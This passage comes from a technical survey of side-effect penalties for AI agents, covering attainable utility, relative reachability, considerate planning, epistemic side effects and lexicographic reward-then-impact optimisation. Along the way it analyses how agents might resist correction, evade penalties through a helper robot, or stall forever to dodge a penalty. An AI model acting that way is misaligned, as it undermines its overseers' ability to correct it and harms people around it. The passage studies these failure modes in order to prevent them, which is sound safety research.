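| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.45 | yes |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0.50 | only if the baseline stays fixed |

All five choose route B over route A in the two-state room, but they can differ on the boxes. If the robot can always put a box back, relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$ assigns no penalty to moving it, so shuffling boxes still ties with stopping. Moving a box usually makes some auxiliary goals slightly easier or harder, which AUP penalises, so under AUP the robot stops.

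### An agent that learns its real task later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, gave a theoretical basis for keeping options open. They consider a game between a human, who knows the true reward $R$, and an assistant, which knows only the probability of each possible reward. The assistant can see the state of the world but learns nothing about $R$ until a random time $t$, when the human announces $R$ in full. The human does nothing else, and the assistant can't influence the timing of the announcement. Rewards depend only on the current state.

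After the announcement, the assistant should follow an optimal policy for $R$. Before it, the assistant's behaviour can't depend on $R$, so each state is worth its average reward $\bar R(s)$. When the announcement comes, the assistant is in some state $s_t$ and can collect the best value available from there. Let $\bar V(s)$ be that best value averaged over the possible rewards. The assistant should therefore maximise

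$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)\right]$$

The first term is the reward expected before the correction, and the second is the ability to pursue whatever the true goal turns out to be.

If the announcement has the same probability $p$ at every step, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. The assistant then does best by maximising the reward $(1-p)\bar R(s) + p\bar V(s)$ with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Turner and colleagues also write this in a form with a baseline:

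$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\bar V(s_i^{\varnothing})\right] - \bar V(s_i)\right)$$

where $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state after $i$ steps of a default policy. The assistant can't change what would have happened by default, so this baseline has no effect on which policy is best. The factor $p/(1-p)$ plays the role of the penalty weight. If the assistant expects a correction after ten steps on average, $p$ is 0.1 and the factor is $1/9$.

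AUP does not follow from this formula, although the two look similar, and Turner and colleagues state that they haven't derived any existing method from their game. AUP takes absolute values, whereas the formula rewards an assistant for gaining options. An assistant rewarded this way might try to prevent the correction if it could. The game excludes this by assuming that the time of the announcement is independent of what the assistant does. That assumption is least plausible for the agents that people would most want to correct.

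The result still supports a tie-break that preserves options. Suppose the owner announces a second task just after the delivery, and the state of the vase doesn't affect reward before then. Routes A and B tie on the first term, so the choice depends on the second. The owner wants flowers in the vase with probability $q$ and shards for a mosaic with probability $m$. Either task is worth 1 when finished, but breaking an intact vase takes the robot one extra step. After the delivery, route A is worth $m$ and route B is worth $q + 0.9m$. Route B is better unless the mosaic is more than ten times as likely as the flowers.

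Turner and colleagues tested AUP against this standard in two small grid worlds by announcing the true reward at step 10. In the first, the agent could push a crate into a corner on its way to the goal, and in the second it could bump into a person. They drew 1,000 random true rewards and compared AUP with an agent that maximised only the original reward. AUP did better on 780 of the rewards in the crate world but on only 493 in the world with the person. The researchers could not explain the difference.

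They also tried the penalty without absolute values and got the same policies. As written, that formula rewards losing options, so these two worlds may be too simple to distinguish a good penalty from a bad one.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Most tests of these measures use grids of a few dozen squares. Several come from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Each of its grids has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance score that measures what the designer really wants.

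In one test environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it afterwards. The agent can't return to the exact starting state after either route. In the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent pushed the box into the corner when the penalty measured only whether it could return to the baseline state. It took the longer route under relative reachability and attainable utility, with all three baselines. Each extra step cost 1 point, so the routes did not tie, and an agent using side effects strictly as a tie-break would have pushed the box into the corner. The experimenters chose the penalty weight that gave the best hidden score, so the results show how each measure can perform when well tuned.

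In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, changing one part of it at a time. The full version used 30 random auxiliary goals and simulated several idle steps ahead.

| Version | Crate | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase on a belt | Pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Only losses count | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
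| One-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Agent never acted as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability was tested counting only losses and using a baseline in which the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well, so the results in the table reflect those two choices more than the use of reachability.

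As few as five random goals were enough to penalise side effects. If the values of different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number to find one that did so by chance. Turner and colleagues concluded that an action that damages one goal tends to damage many others.

In their 2020 work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues counted side effects per episode. The agent in their Sokoban worlds collects coins, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from.

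| Extra reward | Vase on the shortest path | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

They chose the largest weight on future tasks that still let the exact agent collect the full task reward, which makes the weight almost a tie-break. A detour round the vase still earns the full reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so if delay doesn't count, the safe and unsafe routes tie and future tasks decide between them. The neural network, which had to collect only 90 per cent of the full reward, was less reliable than the exact agent but could handle the largest world.

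### SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test. Wainwright and Eckersley built it from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for fragile green patterns, which it can destroy along the way. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) states that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

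*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise that reward, then usually trained for 3.9 million steps on its real task with the AUP penalty. The paper scored side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have existed without the agent.

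| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, often caused fewer side effects than an AUP agent when nothing changed by itself, but it earned less reward. In the world where new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty usually wandered and earned no reward.

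The higher rewards under AUP are possible because these agents were still learning. A penalty can't raise the task reward of a policy that is already optimal. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of those levels. The researchers were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, the opposite of what they had found in small grids.

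Three papers use similar penalties within larger systems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the estimated value of each action with that of doing nothing for one step, and aims to penalise only harmful changes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes AUP one of several weighted terms in an assistant's objective and proves that the assistant's best first action always has the smallest available impact. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers and break ties in favour of a cautious default action.

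### The cost of computing lost options

Relative reachability requires a reachability value for every pair of states. An environment with twenty objects, each in one of two conditions, has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the exact measure was impractical beyond grid worlds, and suggested using a sample of representative states. AUP needs one value function for each auxiliary goal. With one auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a training run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 hours without the penalty.

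These estimates must be more accurate for a tie-break than for a rough penalty. If the true difference between two routes is tiny, a small error in a learned value can put the wrong one first.

### Harms that cost the agent few options

Lindner and colleagues argue that the size of a change is not enough to judge whether it is bad. In their example, an agent running a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it produces, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. If the two reactions earn equal reward, a tie-break using this measure also selects the toxic one. AUP can avoid this mistake only if the toxic waste hinders the auxiliary goals more than the oxygen does.

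Harms far from the agent can also have little effect on its options, which Turner and colleagues list as an open problem in their SafeLife paper. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ of 0.9, a state 100 steps away has a reachability of only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, so making it unreachable adds almost nothing to the penalty. An exact tie-break would still count the loss, but an estimate could easily miss it. Setting $\gamma_r = 1$ removes the effect of distance, but it also removes the penalty for any change the agent can reverse, however long that takes.

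An agent might also evade the penalty through a helper. Suppose the parcel robot switches on a cleaning robot that breaks things to clear its path, but always leaves the parcel robot as able to pursue its auxiliary goals as if it had done nothing. The AUP penalty stays near zero, because it depends only on what the parcel robot can attain. The stepwise baseline makes this evasion easier, because the default includes the cleaning robot once it is running. Relative reachability with a baseline in which the parcel robot never acted gives better protection, because every vase the helper breaks makes some states unreachable.

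Under a strict tie-break, the parcel robot has less reason to use a helper. Before the delivery, it could use one only if that did not reduce its reward. After the delivery, it already gets the lowest possible AUP penalty by doing nothing.

The loss also depends on the agent's abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and future tasks protect the agent's own options. If the parcel robot could replace a broken vase in five steps, the relative reachability score would fall from 0.5 to $(1 - 0.9^5)/2$, or about 0.2. The same damage therefore counts less when the robot is more capable, even if the owner wanted that particular vase.

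A less capable robot can do harm without being penalised. Suppose it jams the lock of a filing cabinet that it cannot open. The staff can no longer get at their files, but an auxiliary goal of fetching a file adds no penalty, because the value the robot can attain for that goal is zero both before and after. If the designer included the staff in the model, so that the robot could get a file by asking them for it, jamming the lock would reduce what the robot can attain, but only because the robot would depend on the staff's access to the files.

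## Plans that spare the goals of other agents

If a robot jams a filing cabinet that it could never open, it keeps all its own options, but the staff can no longer get to their files. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues proposed counting what other agents can still achieve after the acting agent has finished. They worked in classical planning, the same setting as the work on redundant actions in finished plans.

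Ties are usual in this kind of planning. A plan either reaches the goal or doesn't, so unless the designer penalises actions, all working plans are equally good, including one that takes the long route C. A tie-break can therefore protect things however many extra steps that takes.

### Counting changed facts

STRIPS, a standard planning language, describes a state by the set of facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. Let $I$ be the facts true at the start, $G$ the facts the goal requires and $E$ the facts true at the end of a plan. Klassen and colleagues define the plan's side effects as the changes that the goal didn't ask for:

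$$(E \setminus (I \cup G)) \,\cup\, (I \setminus E)$$

The first part contains facts that have become true, and the second, facts that have become false. Using the starting state as the baseline causes no interference here because classical planning assumes that only the agent changes anything.

Suppose the parcel robot's model has five facts: the parcel is at the door, the parcel is on the desk, the robot is at the door, the robot is at the desk, and the vase is intact. The goal is to have the parcel on the desk.

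| Plan | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Route A, then stop | 4 |
| Route B, then stop | 3 |
| Route B, then drive back to the door | 1 |

The plan with the fewest changes sends the robot back to where it started. The remaining side effect is that the parcel has left the door. This happens in every working plan, so it adds the same amount to each plan's count and can't affect the choice. Klassen and McIlraith call such a side effect necessary in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*. Existing planning methods can find facts that must hold at some point in every working plan, and Klassen and McIlraith suggest that a dangerous fact of this kind may be a reason not to pursue the goal at all.

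A plan can also cause changes that last only while it runs. Someone who leaves the front door open while shopping and locks it on returning has changed nothing by the end, but anyone could have walked in. Adding up the distance from the starting state after every step would favour closing the door on the way out, and could separate plans that tie on their final state.

### Goals and routes that others lose

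Counting changed facts treats all changes alike, so Klassen and colleagues also consider how a plan affects other agents. A plan has a *goal side effect* on an agent if the agent could have reached some goal from the starting state, using its own actions, but can't reach it after the plan. It has a *policy side effect* if a particular way of reaching the goal would have worked before the plan but fails after it. Blocking a goal blocks every policy for reaching it, but an agent whose usual policy fails may still find another.

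The designer supplies a list $H$ of goals $g$ that other agents $i$ might have, with a weight $w$ for each. The score to minimise is

$$\sum_{(g,\,i) \in H} w(g,i) \cdot [\,i \text{ can no longer reach } g\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If $w(g,i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ acts next and wants $g$, the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to block whoever comes next.

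In the main example, a robot truck leaks oil as it drives across a grid to a factory, and animals can't enter the oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean only three cells, but it would have to clean four to keep all three goals within reach.

| What the truck does | Goals blocked | Intended routes blocked |
|---|---|---|
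| Drives straight to the factory | 3 | 3 |
| Clears both of the beaver's routes | 1 | 1 |
| Clears the beaver's route to the tree and a new route for the raccoon | 1 | 2 |

The two plans that include cleaning are tied on blocked goals. Breaking the tie by counting blocked routes would favour the plan that serves only the beaver and shuts the raccoon out completely.

The score also treats each goal separately. Suppose the parcel robot uses up one of two spare batteries, and two colleagues each need one. The score is zero because either colleague could still succeed by acting first, even though the other will then go without. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only the next goal, not a sequence of goals, and doesn't cover agents who act at the same time as the robot.

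### Turning side effects into costs

An ordinary planner that minimises cost can find these plans by solving a translated version of the problem. To count changed facts, the translation adds an "end" action, which becomes possible once the plan has reached the goal and rules out further ordinary actions. The planner must then check off every fact outside the goal, at a cost of 1 if the fact has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Ordinary actions cost 0, so the total cost equals the number of side effects.

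For the parcel robot, the minimum cost of a complete plan is 1, but a plan in which the robot also moves boxes and puts them back has the same cost. A designer could exclude the second plan by giving each ordinary action a cost so small that the actions in even a long plan add up to less than the cost of one side effect.

Counting blocked goals takes more work. After the agent reaches its goal, a "clone" action saves a copy of the state. The planner then tries to reach another agent's goal using that agent's actions. If it succeeds, it marks the goal as achieved with no penalty. Otherwise, it adds the goal's weight as a penalty. A "reset" action restores the saved state before the next attempt. The optimal solution therefore begins with a plan for the first agent that leaves as much as possible within reach of the others.

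To count blocked policies, the translation works backwards through the other agent's plan to find the conditions under which it succeeds. If a colleague intends to fill the vase with water and then put flowers in it, one condition is that the vase is intact. The planner only has to check whether these conditions hold when the robot finishes, so it needn't search for a new plan for the colleague.

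Klassen and colleagues tested the translations on the truck problem and on adapted versions of three standard planning domains. Over the ten distinct problems, their results add up as follows:

| Plan chosen | Facts changed | Policies blocked, of 52 | Goals blocked, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that reaches the goal | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest facts changed | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Fewest policies blocked | – | 11 | – |
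| Fewest goals blocked | – | – | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did little to protect the other agents' goals. In one problem, about robots on a tiled floor, the plan chosen to change fewer facts changed two instead of six, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

The ordinary planner needed about half a second per problem. Finding the plan that blocked the fewest of other agents' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, because the planner also had to look for ways to reach those goals. Irrelevant objects slowed the translation. Tripling the number of objects in one problem raised translation time from about 1 second to about 50.

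### The frame problem and minimal change

Minimising change is an old idea in artificial intelligence. Klassen and McIlraith connect their work to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how to state compactly everything that an action doesn't change. A logical theory may list what happens when a robot moves a parcel, but that list doesn't imply that the walls keep their colour. The *qualification problem* concerns the endless conditions an action depends on. McCarthy's example was a car that won't start because of a potato in its tailpipe.

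*Circumscription* is a form of reasoning that assumes chosen properties hold in as few cases as possible. Applied to change, it lets a program conclude that a room's walls are still white if nothing indicates otherwise. Klassen and McIlraith see an incomplete goal as a similar gap in what the program has been told. A planner can sometimes fill that gap by assuming that the person wanted little to change beyond the stated goal.

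In the frame problem, a program assumes minimal change in order to predict what will happen after an action, for example that walls will keep their colour unless something changes it. In the side-effect problem, the program uses minimal change to choose an action, on the assumption that people want everything they didn't mention left as it is. This second assumption is less reliable, because people often welcome improvements they never asked for.

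The choice also depends on the prediction being right. In STRIPS, an action changes only the facts listed in its effects, so if route A breaks a vase and nobody listed that effect, the damage can't influence the choice.

Models built by hand for a single task often contain only the facts that matter to that task. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect that people using models learned from data will be more likely to write incomplete goals, because they may not know which facts the models contain. But they also expect that a large learned model may record facts outside the task, such as whether a vase is intact, so the planner could avoid breaking it.

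### A learning agent that counts other people's returns

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The agent finishes its task, and then others use the same environment. The agent doesn't know what they want, so it has a set of value functions $V$ that they might have, each with a probability $P(V)$. The agent's reward becomes

$$r'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

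A terminal state ends the agent's task, and $F$ summarises how well other agents can do from that state. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are called "caring coefficients". The agent is entirely self-centred when $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, and it ignores its own reward when $\alpha_1 = 0$.

Alamdari and colleagues tried three versions of $F$ in a grid where six agents enter at different points, play with a doll and leave it for the next agent.

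| Version | $F(s')$ | Where the first agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ | close to most of the others |
| Worst case | $\min_V V(s')$ | as near as possible to the agent furthest away |
| Losses only | $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$ | where it was |

In the version that counts only losses, $s_0$ is the starting state. Moving the doll would make things worse for one agent, and the benefit to the others is not counted. An agent that considered only its own future tasks left the doll at its own entrance, and an agent with no extra reward took it away.

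A kitchen test shows why other people's abilities matter. Each table entry gives the robot's extra steps, followed by the next cook's.

| Extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Robot's own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next cook's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut test, the next cook has an allergy, so the kitchen must be disinfected, not just cleaned. A robot without the allergy has no use for a disinfected kitchen. In the salt test, a tall robot that considers its own future tasks may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. In the cookie test, the robot switches on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps.

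The robot loses 1 point for each step, so a strict tie-break would not have helped anyone in these four tests. The salt test does contain a later tie, because once the robot has decided to put the salt away, using either shelf takes one step.

In one grid, three agents have to reach an exit, and the second loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. The first agent's behaviour depends on $\alpha_2$, the weight it gives the second agent. It walks through the garden at a weight of 0 and goes round it at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path. Keeping the third agent out of the garden is worth 20 points to the first agent at a weight of 1 and 200 at a weight of 10, so only the higher weight justifies the fence.

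More consideration for other agents can also lower the average reward. In a larger grid, two agents need the same key to build a box. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent leaves with the key. With a small positive weight, it returns the key with little or no loss of reward, which helps the second agent greatly. At higher weights, it also carries materials for the second agent, and the average reward of the two falls. Most of the benefit comes at low weights, where the rule is closest to a tie-break.

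If the extra reward comes only at the end and the others' returns are negative, an agent can avoid the loss by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-return version of $F$ if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is sure to finish, since going on forever would then give an infinitely negative return. The parcel robot doesn't meet these conditions. Its rewards are zero after the delivery, so it could shuffle boxes forever to avoid a negative $F$. A penalty of 0.001 per action might not stop it, because with a discount factor of 0.9 the future penalties add up to only 0.01.

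### Guessing what others want and weighing it

Both methods depend on a guess about other people's goals. Klassen and colleagues wrote their lists of goals by hand. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues say they haven't addressed how an agent would acquire a realistic distribution over other agents' values.

A wrong estimate of what other agents will need can do more harm than no estimate. Suppose the parcel robot has two equally short routes, one of which breaks the vase while the other jams the filing cabinet. It believes that the next person will need the vase with probability 0.6 and a file with probability 0.4, so it jams the cabinet. If the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, it blocks the next person nine times out of ten, whereas picking a route at random would block them half the time. The robot does not protect goals missing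 from its list, and Klassen and colleagues warn that it may disrupt those goals further to preserve the listed ones.

Even with correct guesses, the designer must compare one person's loss with another's. If one colleague's returns run into the hundreds and another's stay in single figures, the sum mostly reflects the first colleague's returns. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adjusting the caring coefficients to correct for this, but say suitable values may be hard to find. Counting blocked goals avoids the problem of scale, but it gives more influence to agents with more goals on the list, such as the beaver.

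*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) lists other ways to combine people's interests. The agent could consider only the person who would be worst off, give greater weight to people with lower expected returns, or use a voting method within each group. These rules can favour different plans, and the mathematics doesn't determine which rule is fair. A tie-break never weighs the agent's reward against other people's losses, but it still has to compare those losses with each other.

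*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order of priorities. Its agent must first satisfy a limit on harm to others, then pursue its own objective within that limit. The agent would take a longer route to avoid jamming the cabinet, even if that reduced its own reward.

A penalty can also reduce harm by making agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment with language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours lowered the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The results suggest that feedback about the errors an edit had caused can instead help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do them, which is closer to what a tie-break aims for.

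### Side effects on what people believe

A robot can cause trouble by changing what people know, even if it leaves every object intact. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes to knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't specify. If a robot puts the plates in a different cupboard while nobody is watching, their owner will have a false belief about where they are. True beliefs can do harm too. In one of the paper's examples, a virtual assistant correctly tells someone during a pandemic that a shopping mall is open, and that person goes there and gets infected.

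To cover such cases, Klassen and colleagues replace the value of the final state in the considerate agent's reward, $V(s')$, with $V(h, s')$, where $h$ is the history of the person's observations. The history matters because what a person does next depends on what they have seen. If the person saw none of the robot's work, $h$ is empty, and $V$ gives the return they can expect while still acting on their old beliefs.

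They compared this reward with an unmodified one and with one based on the assumption that the person can see everything. In their kitchen, the person can't see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot. The table shows how many points the person loses because of the robot's actions.

| Situation | Unmodified | Assumes the person sees everything | Accounts for what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
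| Person looks for dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person looks for utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person looks for dishes but checks only one cupboard | task fails | 0 | 0 |
| Sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With the full method, the robot gives up four points to put the dishes and utensils back where the person expects them. It also walks round the warning sign instead of knocking it over. In the last test, it closes the cupboard door because a person who saw the food but not its date would eat it and get sick.

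These results depend on the researchers' hand-written policies for the person. The method penalises a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected return. If the parcel robot could deliver equally well with or without misleading someone, and the deception did not lower that person's expected return, the two plans would still tie.

Preferences about agents' beliefs could break that tie. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith extended a planner that can represent what agents believe. Among the plans that reach the goal, the extended planner looks for one that satisfies as many preferences as possible, such as a preference that each agent hold a correct belief about each fact.

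In one test problem, eight agents pass on secrets by making announcements that may be false. Without preferences, the planner found a plan of 4 actions. With preferences for giving the agents true beliefs, it found a plan of 19 actions that satisfied 63 of 64 preferences. The planner minimised only the number of unmet preferences, so it did not penalise the extra actions. With preferences for false beliefs instead, it found a plan of 16 actions that satisfied 51 of them.

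## Reward first, impact second

Once the designer has chosen a measure of change, an agent that knows its environment can find the least intrusive optimal policy by solving two MDPs in a row. Let $c(s,a) \ge 0$ be the impact of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

1. Solve the MDP for reward, which gives $V^*$ and $Q^*$.
2. In each state, keep only the greedy actions, $A^*(s) = \{a : Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)\}$.
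3. Solve the reduced MDP for the least expected impact:

$$D^*(s) = \min_{a \in A^*(s)} \left[ c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, D^*(s') \right]$$

The method works because, with discounting, the optimal set contains exactly the policies that take only greedy actions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) call this the fundamental theorem of MDPs in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. If a policy takes only greedy actions, then after $n$ steps the discounted rewards so far and the discounted best value of the current state, $\gamma^n V^*(s_n)$, still add up to $V^*(s)$ on average. The second part shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the policy collects $V^*(s)$ on average. If a policy ever takes a non-greedy action, its value in that state is below $V^*$, even if it acts optimally afterwards. The reduced MDP therefore contains exactly the policies that are optimal from every state.

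For the parcel robot, let breaking the vase have an impact of 1, moving a box 0.01, and everything else 0. On route A, the vase breaks on the second action.

| Choice | Best value | Greedy? | Least impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.81 | yes | 0.9 |
| Route B | 0.81 | yes | 0 |
| Route C | 0.6561 | no | – |
| Stop after the delivery | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Move a box after the delivery | 0 | yes | 0.01 |

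The robot takes route B and stops. The impact of route A is 0.9 because the formula discounts impact as well as reward. If two tied routes both break a vase, discounting has the odd effect of making the robot pick the one that breaks it later. A designer can leave impact undiscounted if its total is sure to stay finite.

### The same choice as two linear programs

The agent can also choose how often to take each action and derive the policy from those frequencies. Let $d(s,a)$ again be the discounted number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$, and let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that it starts in $s$. The frequencies must satisfy $d \ge 0$ and, for every state $s'$,

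$$\sum_a d(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a)$$

Under this equation, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The reward program maximises $\sum d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ subject to these conditions. The impact program then minimises $\sum d(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ subject to the same conditions and $\sum d(s,a)\,r(s,a) = v$, where $v$ is the maximum found by the reward program. In each state, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $d(s,a)$.

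Both methods reach the same minimum because any frequencies that satisfy the conditions also satisfy

$$v - \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\left[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\right]$$

No term on the right is negative, so the policy earns $v$ only if it never takes a non-greedy action in a state it visits. The linear program allows non-greedy actions in states that the agent never reaches, but these have no effect on reward or impact.

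The extra condition guarantees that the agent loses no reward. A solution always exists, because a finite MDP has at least one deterministic greedy policy and only finitely many to compare. The agent also never needs to randomise. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The frequencies with the highest reward form a corner, an edge or a face of that solid, so their corners also correspond to deterministic policies. Total impact is linear in the frequencies, so it reaches its minimum at one of these corners.

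This last guarantee holds only if impact adds up over steps. Suppose the penalty compares the probabilities of outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, and a courier would have tracked mud through the left or right corridor with equal probability. A robot that always goes left changes each probability by 0.5, while one that chooses by coin toss leaves them unchanged. Randomising therefore has less impact than either fixed choice.

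A designer may also care about the cost of the worst single event instead of the total cost. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) handles this by recording the largest cost so far as part of the state. The planner can then optimise the objectives in order, at each stage keeping only the actions that are optimal or nearly optimal for the earlier ones.

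### Frozen Lake and the trouble with waiting

In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) use Frozen Lake to show how much the second stage can matter. In this standard test, a robot must cross a slippery grid to a target without falling into holes in the ice. Their method first maximises the probability of reaching the target, then minimises the expected number of steps in successful runs.

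On one grid, Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, produced a strategy that took 345 steps on average when set only to maximise the probability of success. The tie-breaking method's strategy had the same probability of success but took 34 steps on average. With Storm's strategy, the robot circled in one part of the grid until it happened to slip out. The shorter strategy still doesn't follow the shortest path, which has 10 steps. Next to one hole, the robot repeatedly steps up and back until a slip carries it to the right, because steering right could make it slip into the hole.

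On 100 random grids, Storm's strategy took at least twice as many steps in 90 per cent of cases, at least ten times as many in 69 per cent, and at least a thousand times as many in 23 per cent. Both stages run in polynomial time and can use existing software.

Frozen Lake has no discounting, and without discounting, a policy that takes only greedy actions may not be optimal. If the parcel robot's discount factor were 1, waiting at the front door would be greedy, because a delivery tomorrow would be worth as much as one today. The robot could then wait forever, taking a greedy action at every step, and never deliver anything. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues avoid this because their second objective counts steps, and waiting forever takes infinitely many.

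The problem gets worse when impact is the second objective. If even route B scuffs the floor a little, waiting forever has the least impact, so the second stage would select it. A designer who wants no discounting therefore has to require the full reward explicitly, as the linear program does, instead of relying on greedy actions. The problem doesn't arise if the first objective is to avoid something, such as a hole, because Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that any combination of greedy actions is then optimal.

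### A preference that one number cannot express

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number, called utility. The axioms concern lotteries over outcomes:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
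- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

An agent that puts reward first and impact second violates continuity. Let $p$ be a delivery with the vase intact, $q$ a delivery with the vase broken, and $r$ no delivery with the vase intact. The agent ranks them in that order. Now consider a mixture that gives $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise. The agent prefers $q$ for any $\alpha$ below 1, because $q$ makes delivery certain, and prefers the mixture when $\alpha = 1$. No value of $\alpha$ makes the mixture and $q$ equally good. The agent would therefore break every vase in the building to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of failing to deliver.

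Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically. In the example, the pairs are $(1,0)$ for $p$, $(1,-1)$ for $q$ and $(0,0)$ for $r$. Adding any multiple of the first number to the second changes no choices, because the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, but adding any nonzero multiple of the second to the first would change some choices.

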